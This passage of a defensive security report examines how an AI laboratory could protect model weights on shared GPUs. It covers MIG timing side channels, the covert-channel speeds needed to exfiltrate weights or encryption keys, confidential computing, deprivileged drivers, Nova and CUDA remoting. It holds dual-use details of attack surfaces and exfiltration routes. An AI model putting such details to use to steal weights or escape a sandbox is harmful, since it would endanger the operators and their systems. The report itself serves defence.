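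NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require customers to share the physical link. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is more persuasive for a laboratory that cares only about its weights. But MIG's hardware divisions are supposed to isolate tenants, and a customer with confidential prompts might reasonably object to another tenant learning how long those prompts are.

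Both MIG attacks used small models that handled one request at a time. A server that processes many requests together would probably be harder to spy on.

### How fast could weights leak?

The fastest reported rates for these timing attacks come from covert channels, in which a program in one partition deliberately sends data to a program in another. *Behind Bars* reports 1,570 bits per second. *PAGE404* reports 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate, or 15,500 with about 5%.

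An attacker can extract a neighbour's weights at these speeds (thousands of bits per second) only if the sender can already read them, for instance through a malicious package in the laboratory's model server. A covert channel would help such a package get data past a network block.

The table shows how long each method would take to copy 16 GB, the amount in the GPUBreach demonstration. The times exclude error correction.

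| Method | Hardware | Needs a program that can already read the weights? | Time for 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000, ECC off | No | 1.5 minutes |
| *PAGE404*, fastest setting | GH200, across MIG partitions | Yes | About 3 months |
| *Behind Bars* | H100, across MIG partitions | Yes | About 2.6 years |

A valuable model may well be much larger than 16 GB, which makes covert channels even less practical for stealing all of it. But either MIG channel could send a small secret, such as a 256-bit encryption key, in a fraction of a second. If that key protects the weights on disk, the attacker may not need to send the weights through the channel.

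For an operator with weights to protect, the choice of method therefore depends on the hardware. On the vulnerable workstation cards, untrusted jobs shouldn't share a GPU with the weights. On an H100, MIG is much safer than time-slicing or MPS, but a separate GPU is safer still because it removes the shared cache and memory. Some timing leaks remain even between separate GPUs, such as the one described in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*.

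### Confidential computing protects in the other direction

While a sandbox protects the host from a job, confidential computing protects the job from the host, including its operating system, its hypervisor and the people who run it. A company might use confidential computing to process private data on a cloud provider's machine without having to trust the provider.

NVIDIA has offered it since the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works from patents, the published driver code and experiments:

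1. An AMD or Intel processor creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor can't use.
2. The host assigns a GPU to this virtual machine. The GPU checks NVIDIA's digital signatures on its firmware and sets up a protected region of its memory.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GSP agree on secret keys, which protect data as it travels between the processor and the GPU.
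4. The GPU produces a signed report that lets the job's owner check that it is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in a trustworthy state.

The GPU has to work on unencrypted data, so the weights are readable in its memory. Protecting them there depends on hardware that blocks outside access.

Confidential computing wouldn't make the laboratory's untrusted job safer to run. A confidential virtual machine confines a job about as well as an ordinary one does, and it prevents the operator from inspecting the job's memory for signs of an attack.

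### Where it could help protect the weights

The laboratory could instead put its model server in a confidential virtual machine with its own GPU, and run the untrusted job elsewhere on the same host. It would encrypt the weights on disk and release the key only after checking the GPU's report and a similar one from the processor.

Suppose the untrusted job then escapes through one of the KVM flaws from 2026 and takes over the host. Normally, it could read the weights from disk or the other GPU. Here, it should find only encrypted files and memory, and the GPU should block access to its protected region. The attacker could still shut down the model server, because confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a job will keep running.

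This is a valuable second barrier, but researchers have found several flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. Anyone who breaks into the laboratory's virtual machine can also get at the weights. An attacker might go through the model server too, since it has to answer queries from outside.

NVIDIA's design is also hard to check. Much of the firmware is closed, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that NVIDIA assigns the same security tasks to different GPU processors in a talk and in its patents. Data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU by several routes, each protected differently, which gives attackers more places to look for a mistake. According to Lin and colleagues, the same research group found that information about the messages between the driver and the GPU can leak, which is far less serious than a leak of the weights. The group reported its findings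 to NVIDIA.

When *Behind Bars* went to press, NVIDIA had not released a driver that combined confidential computing with MIG, so a confidential virtual machine needed at least one whole GPU. Nobody appears to have tested GPUBreach against confidential computing.

*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces the amount of software that can reach the GPU by putting a small monitor program of about 5,600 lines in charge of it. The much larger program that schedules users' requests stays outside the monitor and handles only encrypted data. The version that uses confidential computing also protects the monitor from the host. The system processed up to 7% fewer requests than an unprotected server, or 10.7% fewer with a technique that requires more communication with the GPU.

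Shi and colleagues designed the system to keep users' prompts private, but its monitor also loads the model's weights into the GPU. With some changes, a similar design might keep the weights away from a compromised model server. It would not stop side-channel attacks, which the researchers left out of scope.

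## Can the driver be made safer, or kept away from the job?

Shi and colleagues protected users' prompts by letting only a small program control the GPU. A similar approach could protect the host from a malicious job, either by running the driver without full privileges or by preventing the job from calling it at all. Researchers have built both, and most of the programs they tested slowed by less than 10%. Neither is a finished product for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, so for now most operators must rely on installing fixes sooner.

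### Moving the driver out of the kernel

If the driver ran as an ordinary process instead of in the kernel, an attacker who exploited a bug in it would control only that process. Early versions of Windows NT ran graphics drivers this way, but this was slow, so Microsoft moved them into the kernel with NT 4.

Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, tested in 2025 whether the cost is still so high. The team, from the University of Cambridge, divided a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs into three parts:

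1. Most of the driver moved into an ordinary process. It receives a job's requests as messages, creates memory buffers, submits GPU functions and operates most of the GPU's control registers.
2. The code for the GPU's page tables stayed in the kernel. It creates entries only for memory that the kernel has set aside for GPU buffers, so a malicious driver process can't make the GPU read the rest of main memory.
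3. A general framework in the kernel connects the driver process to the kernel's other graphics code. It also handles interrupts, the signals by which the GPU asks for attention. To respond quickly, it runs a tiny program from the driver in a restricted interpreter, then wakes the driver process to do the rest.

Another version uses CHERI, a processor technology in which each pointer carries limits on the memory it can reach. The driver and the programs that use it share one address space, but each holds pointers only to its own memory. They can send messages by passing pointers instead of copying data, and the processor does less work when switching between them.

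Both versions ran on Morello, Arm's research processor, with a Mali G76 GPU and an experimental operating system based on FreeBSD. The table compares them with the original driver running in that operating system's kernel.

| Version | Average slowdown, computing | Worst slowdown, computing | Average slowdown, graphics | Needs a CHERI processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | 7.9% | 48.2% | 5.5% | No |
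| CHERI compartment | 6% | 36.6% | 5% | Yes |

With the driver in a separate process, two of the 14 computing programs slowed by more than 20% and the others by less than 9%. The added time is roughly the number of GPU functions a program submits multiplied by the extra time each submission takes. If each submission took an extra 20 microseconds, a program would slow by 2% if its functions each ran for a millisecond, and by 20% if they each ran for a tenth of a millisecond. Programs can avoid some of the delay by submitting the next function while the GPU is still busy. The two that slowed by more than 20% instead waited for each function to finish.

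CUDA jobs might lose less time, because a CUDA program submits work through the doorbell without calling the driver, whereas every submission in this system goes through the driver process. Setting up memory would still take longer, as would handling page faults in unified memory.

CHERI's small speed advantage hardly justifies waiting for new processors. The shared address space also needs a defence against attacks that exploit a processor's predictions about which code to run next. The researchers designed one but could only approximate its overhead, because it requires a change to the processor.

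### What the kernel still has to trust

The kernel ended up with more new code than the team had removed. The original driver had 3,209 lines, while the page-table code, the framework and the interpreter total 4,511. The benefit would come with larger drivers, which could all share the framework and the interpreter. One GPU driver in Linux has more than three million lines. The operating system's developers would also vet the code that stays in the kernel, instead of relying on the GPU's manufacturer.

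An attacker who took over the driver process would still control the GPU. Because the process serves every program that uses the GPU, the attacker could probably read those programs' data too. On the laboratory's machine, the weights on disk would be safe, but those in GPU memory might not be. A separate driver process for each GPU would limit the damage, but that requires running several copies of the process at once, which Metzger and colleagues left for later work.

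They expect the approach to suit other GPUs but built it only for Mali. An NVIDIA version would probably need NVIDIA's help, because someone must decide which control registers are safe to give the driver process. Early NVIDIA GPUs had several indirect routes to their registers and memory, so blocking only the obvious route would have left the others open. The kernel would also have to stop the driver process from changing the page tables through the GSP's firmware.

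### Glider's split on AMD and Intel GPUs

*Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) divided GPU drivers differently. It gave each program its own copy of the code that manages buffers and submits work, as a library inside the program's process. A smaller part in the kernel kept programs apart by giving the whole GPU to one program at a time.

On an AMD Radeon HD 6450, this reduced trusted driver code by about 35% and the attack surface (the set of functions that untrusted programs can call) by about 84%. The figures for an Intel GPU were 38% and 90%. An attacker who exploits a bug in the library gains little, because the library serves only the attacker's own program, whereas the Cambridge design uses one driver process for everybody.

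Glider ran about as fast as the original driver, and faster for programs that called the driver often. But it kept checking memory for signals from the GPU, which raised CPU use from about 54% to 75% in one graphics test. Switching the AMD card between programs took 42 microseconds. Only one program could use the GPU at a time, which would be a serious drawback for an operator trying to fill an 80 GB GPU with small jobs.

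The Intel prototype was only a proof of concept, but the AMD one was complete. The AMD prototype therefore shows that AMD hardware can support such a split, though on a basic graphics card. AMD's data-centre GPUs have far more functions, and their standard Linux driver still runs in the kernel with full privileges.

### Nova and the move to Rust

NVIDIA and other Linux developers are writing a new driver, Nova, that stays in the kernel but should contain fewer memory errors. They are using Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could cause out-of-bounds accesses or use-after-free bugs. Rust doesn't catch a missing permission check, though, or a bug in the closed GSP firmware that Nova depends on.

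*Nova*, a talk by two of the project's developers (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026), described how the compiler helps enforce boundaries between the driver's parts. This should prevent many mistakes, but the compiler's checks end before the driver runs. An attacker who gained control of one part would still have the kernel's full privileges, unlike an attacker in the Cambridge team's driver process.

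Nova may help virtual machines first. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* says that one part of the driver, nova-core, can have the GPU's firmware create virtual GPUs. The host can then run little besides nova-core, while each guest runs its own copy along with nova-drm, the part that serves ordinary programs. The project says it wants to keep the host's software small for stability, since a crash there does more harm than one in a guest. Less host software should also give a malicious guest fewer bugs to exploit, which would be welcome after the critical flaw in NVIDIA's vGPU manager in September 2026.

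Nova isn't yet a replacement for the driver that runs CUDA jobs:

- In February 2026, the Linux kernel's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* (2026) gave its aim as replacing nouveau, an older open-source driver, on GPUs that have a GSP.
- In August, code for the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and B200, was added, according to 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026), a Chinese news report.
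- In November, Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá*, reported that part of the vGPU support would enter Linux 7.5 and the rest would arrive no earlier than 7.6.

CUDA was still a topic for discussion at the *Nova GPU Workshop*, a Linux Plumbers Conference session on plans for 2026. In October, Krummrich and Hubbard still described Nova as a driver under development.

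An unofficial driver written mainly in Rust already supports CUDA. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes nvdriver, which replaces `nvidia.ko` and works with NVIDIA's existing libraries. Its developers used AI to help reverse-engineer NVIDIA's driver. They list support for PyTorch and nine generations of GPUs, but have tested it mostly on the V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017.

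The project aims to remove limits that NVIDIA's software imposes, including limits on direct transfers between consumer GPUs. It is experimental, some of its code is still in C, and it would allow more direct traffic between devices, which a sandbox operator wants to avoid. The laboratory shouldn't use it for jobs that might attack it.

### Sending CUDA calls to another process

Instead of changing the driver, an operator can keep the job from calling it. In CUDA remoting, a proxy process owns the GPU and makes CUDA calls for the job. When the small program that doubled a million numbers asks for GPU memory, the request goes through these steps:

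1. A substitute for NVIDIA's CUDA library, loaded in the program's process, intercepts the call.
2. The substitute packs the function's name and arguments into a message and sends it to the proxy, which may be on the same machine or another one.
3. The proxy makes the real CUDA call. NVIDIA's user-mode driver, now in the proxy's process, sends any necessary ioctl commands to the kernel-mode driver.
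4. The proxy returns the result, and the program continues.

The job's container needs no GPU device files or NVIDIA libraries, so the Container Toolkit doesn't have to set it up. This removes the route a malicious image used to attack the toolkit.

Remoting also protects the driver better than gVisor's nvproxy does, because nvproxy forwards values that the job chose. With remoting, NVIDIA's library writes the commands sent to the driver. A job could still make the proxy create a channel, for instance, but couldn't directly choose malformed parameters that might trigger a bug in the channel code.

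### How much slower is remoting?

The speed of API remoting depends heavily on the connection and on how often the program waits for a reply. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Network Requirements for GPU API Remoting in AI Applications*, measured it on A100 and V100 GPUs. An existing open-source system made some programs up to 27 times slower. With their improvements and a 200-gigabit RDMA network, the worst slowdown was 6%, and some programs ran up to 14% faster.

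Most of the improvement came from making the program wait less for the proxy. The substitute library sends a call and lets the program continue before the proxy replies. If the program needs a handle for a new object, the library creates a temporary one, which the proxy later matches to the real object. The library can also answer simple queries itself, such as which GPU the program is using.

With a delay of 5 to 20 microseconds, most of the tested models answered queries with less than 5% overhead. A proxy running on the same machine can easily keep the delay that short. Training may be more sensitive to delay because it involves more exchanges between the processor and the GPU.

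An ordinary office network is much worse. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Gleam*, wanted laptops to borrow GPUs from nearby workstations over a one-gigabit connection. Their prototype gave these times:

| Task | Directly on the GPU machine | Through remoting |
|---|---|---|
| Run a Llama model with 3 billion parameters | 4.04 seconds | 9.10 seconds |
| Run the image generator Stable Diffusion | 2.41 seconds | 4.31 seconds |
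| Load a Llama model with 8 billion parameters | 2.19 seconds | 151.97 seconds |
| Load the same model with its weights already cached on the GPU machine | 2.19 seconds | 9.32 seconds |

Stable Diffusion makes about 18,000 CUDA calls in one step of producing an image, so even a short delay on each call adds up. Loading a model is also slow, because the weights have to cross the network.

### What a remote job can still attack

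The proxy has to accept many kinds of request. Xu and colleagues intercepted more than 1,000 CUDA functions from six libraries. If the proxy mishandles a request, an attacker may gain control of the proxy's process, which has the GPU's device files open. The attacker can then send any command to the kernel-mode driver, as a job in an ordinary container can.

Remoting also makes the closed CUDA libraries more important to security. They process the job's data inside the proxy instead of inside the job's own process, so a bug in them could let an attacker out of the sandbox.

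The job supplies the code that runs on the GPU. If that code is in NVIDIA's intermediate format, NVIDIA's closed-source libraries have to compile it, so an attacker can target the compiler, another complicated program. A remote job could still try a Rowhammer attack or measure a neighbour's timing, because both need little more than permission to run ordinary GPU functions.

Gleam gains some of its speed by weakening isolation. It runs several clients' work in a shared GPU context and lets jobs reuse cached weights. Jobs in the same context share page tables, so a malicious GPU function could probably read another job's model. To isolate jobs, the laboratory would have to give each one its own proxy process and GPU context, and turn off the shared cache.

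Where the proxy runs determines how much an attacker gains by breaking out. If it runs on the host that holds the weights, a driver flaw still exposes them. If it runs in a virtual machine with its own GPU, or on a machine that holds nothing valuable, the attacker has more work to do. The job could then run in a lightweight virtual machine, which would start quickly because it wouldn't need to pin memory for a GPU or load a driver.

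An operator could set up remoting on NVIDIA data-centre GPUs now, since Wang and colleagues built on existing open-source software. But both research teams designed their systems to share GPUs efficiently, not to contain malicious jobs, so the operator would first have to review and harden the proxy. Both systems also support only CUDA. AMD's counterpart, HIP, would need its own substitute libraries and proxy.

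### Why GPU machines get fixes late

Every operator of NVIDIA GPUs can install fixes sooner after their release. This does not protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, but it gives attackers less time to exploit flaws that NVIDIA has made public.

Updating the driver is disruptive because an operator can't replace its kernel modules while programs are using them. The laboratory would have to stop the jobs on all eight GPUs, including the model server. A training run spread over hundreds of machines usually needs all of them, so restarting one interrupts the whole run. Some operators may therefore delay the update for weeks or months until the run finishes.

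Training jobs regularly save their progress, so lost time is a fairly weak reason to delay a driver update. If a job on 1,024 GPUs loses an hour at each update while it reloads and repeats recent work, four updates a year would take 4,096 GPU-hours, or about 0.05% of the year's total.

Teams probably put off driver updates because they fear breaking something. A new driver needs matching user-mode libraries and may also need new versions of Fabric Manager and gVisor. A team halfway through an expensive run has good reason not to change all of these at once.

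NVIDIA's bulletins list when each fix was released but not when operators installed it, so they can't show how long GPU machines typically remain exposed. Preparing a package alone can take weeks, as it did for Amazon's fix for the July 2026 Container Toolkit flaw.

The laboratory could avoid most of the conflict by keeping untrusted code away from long training runs. Machines that run short, untrusted jobs are easy to update. The scheduler stops sending new jobs to a machine, waits for its current jobs to finish, and restarts it with the new driver. Passthrough makes updates even easier because each guest loads its own driver, so the laboratory could update the untrusted guests while the model server keeps running. A fix to the host's kernel would usually still require restarting the host.

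AMD's kernel-mode driver is part of Linux, so its fixes can arrive with ordinary kernel updates. Operators still have to interrupt their GPU jobs to install them.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find driver flaws, but slow updates favour attackers. The AI-assisted source-code analysis behind PwnEscape, for instance, could be applied to GPU drivers as well as networking code.

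NVIDIA has some advantages in this race. It can give an AI system the source code of its closed firmware and libraries, test suspected flaws on its own hardware, and fix them before a release. Nova's developers already receive AI reviews. Courbot's *gpu: nova-core: gsp: warn if data remains after processing a message* (2026), a patch from an NVIDIA engineer, proposed a warning when the driver leaves part of a firmware message unread, which often indicates a bug. An automated reviewer named "Claude Code Review Bot" replied about three hours later. GPUBreach showed why the driver's handling of data from the GPU needs careful checking.

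But closed code gives less protection than it used to. If AI-assisted reverse engineering can help produce a working replacement for `nvidia.ko`, attackers can use similar methods to look for flaws in the libraries and perhaps the firmware.

AI may help attackers most just after NVIDIA publishes a fix, because it can speed up the comparison of old and new source code and help write an exploit. An operator who takes 30 days to install each update is protected in time if the exploit takes 40 days to write, but is exposed for 25 days if AI cuts the writing time to five.

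If NVIDIA found more flaws in its driver, that wouldn't help an operator who takes weeks to update much at first, because each published fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw. AI therefore probably helps attackers more on machines that take weeks to update, and defenders more on machines that update within a few days. Over several years, defenders could gain the advantage on both if AI removes old flaws faster than new releases add them.
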